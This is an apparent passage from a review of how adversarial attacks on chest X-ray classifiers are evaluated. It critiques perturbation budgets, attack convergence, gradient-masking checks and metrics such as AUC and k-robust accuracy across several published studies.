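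The last column of the table shows the pixel scale of a popular library. *TorchXRayVision* (2021) describes this open-source collection of chest X-ray datasets and trained classifiers, all of which require pixels between −1024 and 1024. The developers call the origin of this range arbitrary. The example code in the library's documentation converts an 8-bit image to this range before passing it to the classifier, so one shade is 2048/255, or about 8 units. If someone ran PGD on these inputs with ε = 8/255, without converting the budget, the attack would change each pixel by at most 1/256 of a shade, and the classifier would look almost invulnerable. If the attack software also clipped pixels to its default range of 0 to 1, which covers about an eighth of a shade here, the clipping would erase the radiograph and any classifier would fail.

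Ghamizi and colleagues use classifiers from this library and give their budgets as fractions of 255, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They do not mention a conversion, but the shade values below for their attacks are based on the assumption that they made one.

### Bit depth and image size

Rounding in an 8-bit copy of a radiograph erases any change smaller than half a shade. This can happen to Carlini-Wagner perturbations. The smallest budget in Ghamizi and colleagues' study is exactly half a shade. Changes this small still work if the attacker can feed numbers directly into the network or if the file has more bits. A 12-bit file has 4,096 shades, so half a shade on the 8-bit scale corresponds to about 8 of its shades and is not lost when the file is saved. An attack that fails on 8-bit copies might therefore succeed on the hospital's own file.

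How an image is converted to 8 bits also matters. TorchXRayVision's developers chose to map the full range of values a file format can hold onto the library's own scale, to avoid increasing an image's contrast arbitrarily. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) used the same scale to make bit depth uniform across datasets. Other software stretches each image so that its darkest pixel becomes black and its brightest white. If a radiograph uses only half of the possible range, stretching doubles its contrast, so one shade in the stretched copy equals half a shade in the unstretched one.

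The same L∞ budget allows a perturbation with a larger L2 norm on a larger image. If every pixel of a grey 224 by 224 image moves by 1/255, the L2 norm is 224/255, or 0.88. At 299 by 299 it is 1.17, and at 512 by 512 it is 2.01. This affects comparisons between architectures that take images of different sizes. Rao and colleagues gave Inception-v3 images of 299 by 299 pixels and their other networks 224 by 224. TorchXRayVision's DenseNet takes 224 by 224 pixels and its ResNet 512 by 512, so an attack with the same ε can make a perturbation with an L2 norm 2.3 times as large on the ResNet. By the square-root rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the difference in image size alone would make the ResNet about 2.3 times as vulnerable, whatever its architecture.

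### Putting Carlini-Wagner on the same scale

PGD that can change each pixel by at most one shade is scored by its success rate, while the Carlini-Wagner attack is scored by its distortion, the size of the change it makes to each image. Because nothing limits that distortion, the Carlini-Wagner success rate should be 100% on any classifier. A table that shows 70% for PGD and 100% for Carlini-Wagner therefore compares a limited attack with an unlimited one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used guide to testing, recommends that papers report an unlimited attack's distortion instead of its success rate.

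Converting an L∞ limit into an L2 limit does not make two attacks comparable. Every perturbation within one shade per pixel has an L2 norm of at most 0.88 on a 224 by 224 image, but a perturbation with an L2 norm of only 0.5 may change one pixel by 30 shades. A perfect L2 attack with a limit of 0.88 would therefore succeed at least as often as a perfect L∞ attack with a limit of one shade, because it has more perturbations to choose from. The L2 norm also depends on how it is calculated. For a perturbation with a norm of 0.88, software that counts the three identical colour channels separately gives 1.52, and Athalye and colleagues, who normalize by the number of pixels, would get about 0.004.

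There are two fair ways to build the table. One is to set an L2 limit in advance, count every Carlini-Wagner perturbation above it as a failure, and run PGD under the same limit. The other is to plot accuracy against perturbation budget for each attack, using the same norm throughout. The Carlini-Wagner curve takes almost no extra computation. Suppose the smallest perturbations found for five radiographs have lengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5. At a budget of 0.5, three of the five images are misclassified, so robust accuracy is 40%. Repeating this count at other budgets gives the rest of the curve. PGD needs a new run for every budget, or a binary search for the smallest budget that works on each image.

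If a paper reports only one number, the median smallest perturbation is a good choice. In the example, the median is 0.4, whereas the mean is 0.58 because one image needs an unusually large perturbation. Images on which the attack fails can be counted as needing an infinite perturbation, and the median stays finite as long as they make up less than half of the images. Leaving failures out would make an attack that succeeds only on easy images look better than it is.

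Recent guidance also favours curves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that an attack can do well at one ε and poorly at another, and measures an attack's strength by the area under the accuracy curve, where a smaller area means a stronger attack. It also calls for checking implementations and giving attacks equal computing budgets. Curl and colleagues add that a success rate does not show how large or visible the perturbations are, and recommend reporting the L2 norm and image similarity alongside it.

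Researchers who can test only a few budgets should avoid the flat ends of the curve. At a budget so large that every network scores 0%, all architectures look equally weak. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), a study of attacks on photographs, used larger budgets for hardened classifiers to keep success rates away from both extremes. However, it interprets those budgets only within each model, without pooling them across classifiers. To rank a DenseNet against a vision transformer, a study needs at least one budget that is informative for both.

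### Steps, restarts and AutoAttack

Two attacks with equal budgets are not compared at equal strength if one stops too early. With a budget of 8 shades and a step of one shade, PGD cannot move a pixel from its original value to the limit in five steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. For photographs with a budget of 8 shades, they expect attacks to converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. Published chest X-ray attacks often use 20 to 40. Carlini and colleagues also recommend random starts and mention that at least 10 have proved effective. They see little value in running both BIM and PGD because the two are so similar. The attacks in a study that reports FGSM, BIM and PGD are therefore less varied than they may appear.

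*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, which was meant to spare the user these choices. The user sets only the number of steps. The attack starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at fixed points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and that check left the step size unchanged. After each halving it continues from the image with the highest loss so far, so the search starts broad and gradually shifts to refining the best image found.

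The choice of loss turned out to matter more than the step size. On 43 hardened classifiers of photographs and digits, the best ordinary PGD setting with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD with the same loss lowered this to 54.00%. Replacing cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner margin, while keeping ordinary PGD, lowered it to 50.42%. Croce and Hein also designed a loss of their own, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

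$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the usual margin with its sign reversed. The denominator cancels the scale of the logits, so a network cannot appear more robust just because its logits are larger.

AutoAttack combines four attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy; Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss; FAB, which minimizes the size of the perturbation; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. One classifier kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under the DLR version, so testing it with only the first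 attack would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

AutoAttack does not fit most chest X-ray classifiers without changes. Its DLR loss needs a third-highest logit, and the targeted version needs a fourth, so neither works for a yes-or-no classifier. A multi-label classifier has enough logits, but DLR then has the same problem as the original Carlini-Wagner margin. A sensible adaptation would keep Auto-PGD's step rule and the random search, and use the threshold margin of Song and colleagues as the loss. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also combines attacks, but uses only smallest-change attacks. For each of four norms, it plots a curve of the worst case that a given set of these attacks can produce. Users can then choose how much computing time to spend on a tighter estimate.

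### Signs that an attack has failed

An attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the search missed an adversarial example that exists. Gradient masking, in which the gradients give the attack no useful direction, is a common cause of failed searches. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

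Very large logits are enough to mask a classifier's gradients, even without a deliberate defence, because they make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The same thing happens in defensive distillation. Croce and Hein got a much more accurate estimate of one such classifier's robustness by dividing its logits by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of trouble, and Carlini and colleagues include similar tests in their guide. Each rests on a simple argument about what a working attack must be able to do:

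- BIM and PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM. They can correct their direction after the first step, so if FGSM wins, the longer search has probably got stuck or used a bad step size.
- A larger budget should never leave the classifier more accurate, because every perturbation that the smaller budget permits is still available.
- A white-box attack should beat a transfer attack. An attacker with the target's weights could always run the transfer attack as well, so the extra knowledge cannot hurt. The same goes for attacks that do without gradients.
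- With an unlimited budget, every classifier should fail, since the attacker could swap in another patient's radiograph. Half the range from black to white is already enough to turn every image into the same flat grey. All patients then get the same score, and the AUC can be no better than 0.5.
- Random noise should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Its effects on the logit mostly cancel, so if it succeeds where the gradient fails, the gradient was pointing the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more random samples.

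Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image. Two attacks with the same average success rate can succeed on different radiographs, and even a few images on which only the transfer attack works are worth examining.

The tests can expose a failed attack, but an attack that passes them may still be weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to the habit of treating the five signs as conclusive. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and argue that masked gradients do not always show these signs. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that their list might not cover every case.

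### A budget sweep in which accuracy rose

Ghamizi and colleagues varied the PGD budget and measured top-k accuracy, the share of the k highest-scoring labels that are also among the k highest-ranked true labels. Top-3 accuracy fell from 34.56% at half a shade to 13% at 4 shades, but top-1 accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the budget grew. They tested 5,120 images per dataset, so chance variation would be only a few tenths of a percentage point, too small to explain the rise.

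They suggest that 25 steps were too few to explore the larger space. That is possible: results at half a shade were about the same with 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps, but the paper describes no such test at larger budgets. However, top-3 accuracy fell steeply, so the attack evidently made good use of its larger budget, and it is hard to see why a shortage of steps would weaken its effect on only the top label.

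A mismatch between the attack's loss and the measure explains more. An attack can raise a loss that adds up errors over all labels by causing false alarms as well as missed diseases, and nothing in that loss specifically pushes the true top label out of first place. A radiograph without any of the diseases has no true top label. Its true labels are all 0, the formula has no rule for breaking the tie, and typical software would pick a label by its position in the list. A false alarm for that label would then count as a correct answer.

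The same paper's transfer results support this reading. A white-box attack with a budget of one shade reduced the top-1 accuracy of the DenseNet-121 trained on three combined datasets to 4.78%. Transfer attacks from five other networks reduced it further, to between 2.25% and 2.53%, so the white-box attack failed the check that it should be stronger than transfer attacks. It passed for top-3 accuracy, which it reduced to 32.12%, compared with 36.12% to 36.78% for the transfer attacks.

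The five transfer figures are so close together that the transferred perturbations may have done almost nothing. In that case, this classifier's top-1 accuracy was about 2.4% before any attack. Ranking 18 labels at random would give 5.6%, so an attack that randomized the ranking would raise top-1 accuracy. It would also lower top-3 accuracy from about 36% towards its random level of 16.7%. This would explain both trends in the sweep if the sweep used this classifier, which seems likely from its numbers. Ghamizi and colleagues do not report clean top-k accuracy, so this remains a conjecture.

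Recording the loss at each budget would help decide between the two explanations. If the loss keeps growing while top-1 accuracy rises, the search works, but top-1 accuracy does not track the loss it maximizes. If the loss stalls or falls, the attack needs more steps or a different step size.

### A sweep in which attacks seemed to weaken

Rao and colleagues concluded from their sweeps on CheXpert that too many iterations and too large a perturbation make attacks less effective. In the iteration sweep, the average AUC dropped sharply over the first 10 iterations and then fluctuated without falling further, which they attribute to excessive noise. But clipping keeps the perturbation within ε regardless of the number of iterations, and the plateau looks like convergence. The AUC also had little room to fall further, since PGD had lowered it to 0.027 in their main white-box test of DenseNet-121,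 and the minimum is 0. The fluctuations would matter less if the attack kept the most damaging image from the whole run instead of the last one.

The second sweep used 40 steps and varied ε. The AUC fell quickly up to about 0.1, but rose again from about 0.25 for one attack and from 0.3 for PGD, which fails the budget check. The L2 distance between the clean and attacked images stopped growing at large ε and even declined, so the attacks were changing the image less despite a larger budget. A small fixed step could explain why the distance levelled off, because it limits how far 40 steps can move a pixel, but not why the distance shrank. Steps that grow with the budget might explain the decline, by making pixels swing back and forth without settling. The paper does not give the step size, so the cause is unknown, but the rise in AUC is evidence of a poor search rather than a limit on what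 large perturbations can do.

A sweep can avoid such upturns by starting each run from the perturbation found at the next smaller budget and keeping that perturbation if the new one is less effective.

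## Which measure shows the damage an attack does?

No single number shows all the damage, because an attack can hide diseases, cause false alarms or do both, and every common measure misses some of these errors. Four radiographs are enough to demonstrate this.

Suppose a classifier gives two patients with a pneumothorax scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and two healthy people scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and reports the disease if the score is at least 0.5. All four answers are right. Accuracy is the share of right answers, and the attack success rate here is simply the rest. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images in which the classifier reports the disease, and specificity is the share of healthy images in which it does not. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive reports that are correct. With TP for correctly reported diseases, FP for false alarms and FN for missed diseases,

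$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Three attacks on these images give very different results:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.40 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Every score crosses the threshold | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Every score falls | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.05, 0.10 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
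| Every score rises | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.70 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.67 | 1 |

When every score falls, the classifier misses both pneumothoraces, yet the AUC stays at 1 because both patients still score higher than both healthy people. A threshold of 0.2 would separate the two groups perfectly, but the hospital doesn't know about the attack, so its software keeps the threshold at 0.5. A study that reported only the AUC would therefore show no damage from this attack.

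Accuracy and success rate have a different weakness, because both are 50% whether every score falls or every score rises. The first attack leaves two patients with an undetected pneumothorax, while the second sends two healthy people for a further check. Sensitivity differs between these attacks, but it would not reflect the harm from false alarms. F1 also differs, but it does not count healthy images that the classifier gets right, and a classifier that reports the disease in every image still gets 0.67 here. Sensitivity and specificity at the threshold used in practice, together with the AUC, would describe all three attacks correctly.

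### Rare diseases and several labels

Accuracy can understate the damage even more when a disease is rare. *CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) used a test set of 3,590 radiographs with one label each, of which 1,620 were healthy, 187 showed a pneumothorax and 143 showed cancer. An attack that made a classifier miss every pneumothorax would lower accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, and one that made it miss every cancer would lower accuracy by at most 4.0. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging each class's accuracy, which gives all classes equal weight.

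F1 changes with the proportion of diseased images in the test set, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of diseased images and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy ones. Its F1 is 0.84 if half of the images show the disease, but 0.43 if only 5% do. An attack may therefore not be the cause of a lower F1 on another test set.

With more than two classes, there are also several ways to average F1. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Chest X-Ray Classification* (Lee, Wong and Ebadi, 2026) tested six networks on normal, tuberculosis and COVID-19 images. On the more balanced of its two datasets, F1 equals accuracy for MobileNet and DeiT. For the other four networks, it equals $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy, in 31 of 32 cases. The networks' F1 values therefore seem to come from two different calculations. Under BIM, ResNet-50 leads DeiT by much more in F1 (0.697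 to 0.462) than in accuracy (0.535 to 0.462).

For multi-label classifiers, Song and colleagues used the Hamming loss, the share of yes-or-no decisions that are wrong. This loss can be low even when a classifier misses every disease. If a radiograph shows one of 14 diseases, a classifier that reports none gets 13 of the 14 decisions right, so its Hamming loss is only 7%. Song and colleagues also calculated the AUC within each image, which shows whether the diseases that are present score higher than the absent ones. The usual AUC compares different patients' scores for the same disease. An attack can damage one of these rankings more than the other, so a paper needs to specify which AUC it reports.

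### Why the AUC can fall far below 0.5

PGD lowered the AUC to 0.027 in Rao and colleagues' test, far below the 0.5 of a classifier that guesses. An AUC this low means that the classifier ranked nearly every healthy image above nearly every diseased one, which takes as much information about the labels as ranking them correctly. An untargeted white-box attack uses each image's label in its loss, so it pushes the score down if the disease is present and up if it is absent.

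A simple model shows how quickly this reverses the ranking. Suppose the logits of diseased and healthy images follow two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means that are Δ apart. If the attack moves every logit by $d$ in the wrong direction, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 2d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A clean AUC of 0.80 corresponds to Δ = 1.19σ. At $d$ = 0.6σ the curves coincide and the AUC is about 0.5. At $d$ = σ it is 0.28, and at $d$ = 2σ it is 0.02. Only between about 0.51σ and 0.68σ does it lie within 0.05 of chance, so a strong attack should pass through this narrow range and continue downwards.

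An AUC that stays near 0.5 under many attacks may have another explanation. If the classifier gives every image the same score, all pairs are tied and the AUC is exactly 0.5. Noise strong enough to hide the anatomy would also bring the AUC close to 0.5, as would a programming error that matches images with the wrong labels. An average over several diseases can be near 0.5 when the ranking is reversed for some diseases and intact for others.

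Without a defence, AUCs in Lee and colleagues' study range from 0.44 to 0.55, while accuracy ranges from 0.001 to 0.585. The lowest accuracy comes from a PGD transfer attack on ResNet-50, after which the model classified about one of 1,031 images correctly. Guessing would get about a third of them right. Being wrong this consistently requires information about the labels, but the AUC of 0.529 is close to chance. Both figures could be right if the correct class regularly came a close second, but that would be an odd result for such a damaging attack. An evaluation error seems at least as likely.

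Pal and colleagues report AUCs between 0.496 and 0.564 for FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on three multi-disease classifiers. These could be averages over diseases, and results for each disease would show whether the attacks affected some more than others.

### Which images count

Success rates that include images the classifier already got wrong make networks with better clean performance look more robust. Suppose attacks reduce one network's accuracy from 95% to 38% and another's from 70% to 28%. In both cases, the attack causes errors on 60% of the images the network had classified correctly. Counting all errors gives success rates of 62% and 72%, so the second network looks more vulnerable only because it was less accurate before the attack. In an extreme case, Curl and colleagues counted all errors of networks that they had never trained on medical images, so much of the success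 rate they reported may not be due to the attacks.

Defences that reject suspicious images also change the denominator. Lee and colleagues tested a filter that compares an image's internal features with those of clean training images and rejects unusual ones. With the filter, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 0.969 and an AUC of 0.998 under all four attacks, both white-box and transferred. They explain that these figures cover only the images that passed the filter. A filter that rejected every altered image would give the same figures even if the classifier could not withstand any attack. Accuracy should therefore be reported with the share of attacked images rejected and the share of clean images rejected by mistake.

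Pal and colleagues write that they retained successful adversarial images for further evaluation. In their binary test for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, an attack succeeds when it moves the score across 0.5. If the AUC calculation used only successful images, every diseased image would score below 0.5 and every healthy one above it, so the AUC would be 0. The lowest AUC they report for that test is 0.3885, so they presumably included failed attempts as well. The success rate would help show how many.

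Their study also shows why every result needs the clean figure beside it. Their EfficientNet's AUC for atelectasis was 0.66 under PGD, but it was only 0.68 on clean images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) sets a good example by reporting adversarially trained classifiers' clean balanced accuracy next to their balanced accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. On PneumoniaMNIST, a version of the Guangzhou children's radiographs, their balanced accuracy fell from 83.68% to 73.85%. Classifiers that relied on fragile image patterns fell to 0% under the same attack.

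### Sixteen studies and a new measure

Ghamizi and colleagues posted their critique of this research in December 2022 and presented it at the SafeAI workshop of the AAAI conference in 2023. They found problems besides the narrow choice of tasks and architectures described earlier. Each of the 16 publications they reviewed drew conclusions from only one chest X-ray dataset, and only five looked beyond white-box attacks. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks such as PGD or Carlini-Wagner, but with very few iterations and small budgets. Two tested strong defences, and five tested defences that were weak or already broken.

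Of the publications in the review, ten used accuracy as a measure, five AUC and four the success rate. The review lists none with sensitivity or F1, and only one with a confusion matrix, which counts the right and wrong answers for each class and so separates missed diseases from false alarms. The review also lists five publications that tested adversarial attacks on COVID-19 classifiers, although *Enhancing COVID-19 classification of X-ray images with hybrid deep transfer learning models* states that nobody had done so.

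Ghamizi and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy suits chest X-rays poorly because diseases occur together and radiologists disagree about them. They propose *k-robust accuracy*, the top-k accuracy from the budget sweep described earlier, measured under attack. For an image $x$ with true labels $y$ and predicted scores $\hat y$, it is

$$\mathrm{acc}_k(x,y) = \frac{\big|\,\mathrm{top}_k(y)\cap \mathrm{top}_k(\hat y)\,\big|}{k}$$

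averaged over all images. If the true top three are pneumothorax, mass and effusion (fluid around the lung), and the classifier ranks pneumothorax, mass and infiltration highest, the image scores two thirds at k = 3. No threshold is involved, so the measure does not depend on how well each disease's threshold was chosen.

K-robust accuracy can therefore also miss the same failure as the AUC. If an attack lowers all scores equally, their order and the k-robust accuracy stay the same, even though the classifier may no longer report any disease. The measure can also stay the same when the order changes. Suppose an attack on the image above moves pneumothorax, the one emergency, to last place and effusion into the top three, beside mass and infiltration. The image still scores two thirds. *When Measures are Unreliable* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack on photographs that deliberately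 pushes a chosen label out of the top k and moves other true labels up, so that the usual top-k measures barely fall.

True labels tied at 0, which may have distorted the budget sweep, also limit how high k-robust accuracy can go. If a radiograph shows one disease, only the first of its true top three is well defined, and two of the 17 absent diseases fill the other places. Even a perfect classifier would match these only by luck. On such images it would average about 41% at k = 3:

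$$\frac{1 + 2\cdot\frac{2}{17}}{3} \approx 0.41$$

On images with none of the 18 diseases, it would get about 17%. A 3-robust accuracy of 35% could therefore be close to the best possible result or far below it, depending on how many diseases the test images show.

### One attack, six training sets

Ghamizi and colleagues attacked six DenseNet-121 classifiers that differed only in their training data: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, PadChest, MIMIC-CXR, a pneumonia dataset from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), and a combination of the first three. The attack was PGD with 25 steps and a budget of 1/255, on 5,120 images from ChestX-ray14. They attacked each classifier directly and with perturbations computed on each of the other five:

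| Training data | k = 1, white-box | k = 1, five transfer attacks | k = 3, white-box | k = 3, five transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.78% | 15.66–15.81% | 21.41% | 21.59–21.75% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 1.31–1.38% | 6.28% | 6.09–6.41% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 9.00–9.97% | 34.94% | 34.88–35.41% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 8.16% | 8.00–8.47% | 27.94% | 27.00–27.47% |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 7.09–7.28% | 21.16% | 26.06–27.62% |
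| Three combined | 4.78% | 2.25–2.53% | 32.12% | 36.12–36.78% |

Averaged over all six attacks, the ChestX-ray14 classifier is the most robust at k = 1, with 15.4%, but the classifier trained on three datasets leads at k = 3, with 35.6%. Under white-box attacks alone, the lead passes from the ChestX-ray14 classifier to the PadChest one. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure can change which classifier looks most robust, that the ChestX-ray14 classifier is ten times as robust as the CheXpert one, and that earlier reports of 100% success for PGD are far from true.

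These last two conclusions are much weaker because the tables do not give k-accuracy on clean images. The only figure for clean images is an average AUC above 0.79 for every classifier, and k-accuracy cannot be calculated from AUC. The CheXpert classifier's k-accuracy of 1.6% could mean that the attack greatly reduced it or that it was almost as low on clean images. It is below the 5.6% expected from a random ranking of 18 labels, possibly because these classifiers give meaningless outputs for diseases missing from their training data. If one of those outputs is always high, it ranks first on every image, even without an attack.

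The transferred perturbations may have changed almost nothing, as the earlier look at the combined classifier suggested. Under them, the ChestX-ray14 classifier's 1-accuracy stayed between 15.66% and 15.81%, a spread of about eight images in 5,120. If the perturbations had almost no effect, its 1-accuracy on clean images was about 15.7%, and the white-box attack lowered it by only two points. The CheXpert classifier would then have lost nothing. At k = 3, clear damage would appear only for the RSNA and combined classifiers, with losses of about six and four points. One run on unaltered images would have settled this conjecture.

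The comparison with earlier success rates has another problem. The same paper defines the success rate as one minus accuracy, which gives 84% to 99% for these classifiers at k = 1. Those rates are fairly close to 100%, and the earlier studies mostly used binary tasks.

The choice of test images mattered as much as the training data. Under white-box attack, the ChestX-ray14 classifier's 1-robust accuracy was 13.78% on images from its own dataset, 34.38% on CheXpert images and 3.31% on PadChest images. On PadChest images at k = 3, the PadChest classifier scored 53.59% and the ChestX-ray14 classifier scored 13.88%. Testing on images from the training dataset did not reliably raise accuracy. The table has no clean figures, so an attack's effect can't be separated from the ordinary loss of performance on another hospital's images.

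Two of the paper's generalizations do not fit its own results. It describes CheXpert images as the most vulnerable for every classifier except the one trained on ChestX-ray14, but this holds for three of the other five classifiers at k = 1 and two at k = 3. It also concludes that mixing datasets makes classifiers less robust, although the mixed classifier has the highest average at k = 3. The paper does not report clean k-accuracy for its comparison of a ResNet with a DenseNet on three test sets either.

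### Weighting errors by risk

Confusing two diseases with similar treatment usually does less harm than confusing two with very different treatment. To include this in an attack, Ghamizi and colleagues counted how often diseases occur together in ChestX-ray14. Infiltration and atelectasis are a common pair, for example, while infiltration and pneumothorax rarely occur together. From the inverse of these counts they built a matrix $C$, in which a high value marks an unlikely pair. The attack takes the disease $y^*$ that the classifier ranks highest and uses the row $C(y^*)$ as its target, so PGD pushes the scores towards diseases that seldom accompany $y^*$. The risk measure is the sum of the scores after the attack, each multiplied by its value in that row:

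$$\mathrm{RISK} = \sum_i \hat y_i(x^*)\, C_i(y^*)$$

A low value is good. It means that the classifier gives unlikely diseases low scores even under attack.

With binary cross-entropy as its loss, this attack lowered the ChestX-ray14 classifier's 1-robust accuracy to 2.69%, compared with 13.78% under the untargeted attack. The combined classifier's 3-robust accuracy fell to 11.12%, compared with 32.12%. Two other losses gave similar results. One reason for the larger drops may be that the attack's target suits the measure better. If the matrix counts a disease as occurring with itself, $y^*$ gets a low target and the attack directly pushes the top disease out of first place. The budget sweep suggested that the untargeted loss does not do this. The comparison therefore shows that the untargeted attack missed much of the vulnerability, but it does not necessarily show that unlikely diseases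 are easier to induce.

Co-occurrence is also only a rough proxy for risk. A missed pneumothorax is dangerous whatever the classifier reports in its place, and radiologists may be most likely to notice errors that produce an implausible combination of diseases. Rare diseases seldom co-occur with other diseases, so they may count as high-risk simply because they are rare, unless the normalization corrects for this.

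The risk scores did not correlate with any of the other measures, which were also inconsistent with each other. The RSNA classifier had the lowest mean squared error of the six, but its 1-robust and 3-robust accuracy were both 0%. Its error may be small because it has outputs for diseases it never learned, and attacks hardly change those outputs. For three classifiers, the AUC was 0.50 under all three losses. Tied scores or a software default are a more likely explanation than nine attacks that all reduced the AUC exactly to chance.

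### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Three recent studies have adopted some of this advice, but none uses k-robust accuracy or weights errors by how often diseases occur together. Lee and colleagues test six networks on two image collections and report accuracy, F1 and AUC before and after the attacks. However, they assign each image to only one of three classes, so they do not test images labelled with several diseases. Pal and colleagues test both a binary and a multi-disease task on three architectures and report clean AUCs. Curl and colleagues compare seven architectures and add image-similarity scores, which measure the perturbation rather than the classifier's errors.

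Rafferty and colleagues test seven architectures on only one dataset, but they come closest to capturing clinical risk. Their attack changes findings in a radiology report, as if a doctor had missed or misread them, and generates a new radiograph from the altered text. They also relabelled their images with a radiologist's help because they considered the automatic labels unreliable.

When an attack generates new images, researchers need to check whether the original labels are still right. Pal and colleagues asked a clinician to compare radiographs before and after their own generator-based attack. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of images in the binary task but only 73.8% in the multi-disease task. For about a quarter of the multi-disease images, then, a changed prediction may not have been an error.

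## How far does each attack degrade chest X-ray classifiers?

BIM and PGD can make an undefended chest X-ray classifier misclassify every test image while changing each pixel by at most one shade of grey. FGSM is almost as effective at that limit and is clearly weaker only at smaller ones. The evidence for this ranking comes mostly from one study of one architecture. Several later studies report much weaker attacks, but their results seem to reflect failed attacks more than robust classifiers.

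### Early tests that ended at zero

The 2018 experiment in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* attacked a ResNet-50 that distinguished ChestX-ray14 radiographs with a pneumothorax from those with no finding. The main attack was PGD with 20 steps and a maximum change of 0.02 per pixel, or about five gray levels in an 8-bit image if pixel values were scaled from 0 to 1. The experiment also tested transferred attacks, which were generated using a second, independently trained ResNet-50.

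| Test images | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.9% | 0.937 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% | 0.000 |
| PGD, transferred | 15.1% | 0.014 |
| Ordinary patch | 92.1% | 0.539 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.00% | 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 9.7% | 0.004 |

An adversarial patch is a picture that the attacker computes once and can then paste onto any radiograph. The researchers optimized theirs over the whole training set, varying its position and rotation. The patch is visible, so it tests a different threat from a slight perturbation. The ordinary patch was a control, made from the image that the classifier most confidently assigned to the wrong class. It left accuracy almost unchanged, so covering part of the lungs does not by itself explain the damage from the adversarial patch.

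In the same year, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tried ten attacks on two larger convolutional networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large. Five used gradients: FGSM, BIM, PGD, L-BFGS (an early optimization attack) and DeepFool, which, like the Carlini-Wagner attack, searches for a small change that moves the image across the decision boundary. They also built a second version of each network with a different kind of pooling, the operation that shrinks the image between layers. Max pooling keeps the strongest response in each small area, while average pooling takes the mean. They expected average pooling to resist attacks better because it does not depend on a single pixel.

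| Network and pooling | Clean accuracy | Five gradient attacks, white-box | Same attacks, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2, max | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.43–0.46 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, average | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.51–0.52 |
| NASNet-Large, max | 0.73 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.51–0.53 |
| NASNet-Large, average | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.58–0.59 |

The white-box results can't be used to rank the attacks, because the software increased each perturbation until the classifier's prediction changed, then searched for the smallest size that still worked, rather than holding all attacks to a fixed budget. Almost any attack with a useful gradient reduces accuracy to 0% under that rule. The perturbation sizes would have been informative, but the paper does not report them.

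The transfer results don't show a clear difference between the attacks either. With max pooling, accuracy was two or three percentage points higher under FGSM than under the others, a difference of only four to six of the 200 test images. These perturbations were also unlikely to transfer well, because the search stopped just past the decision boundary of the network it was run on. The transferred PGD attack on the pneumothorax classifier could use its whole perturbation budget, and its surrogate had the same architecture as the target. It reduced accuracy to 15.1%.

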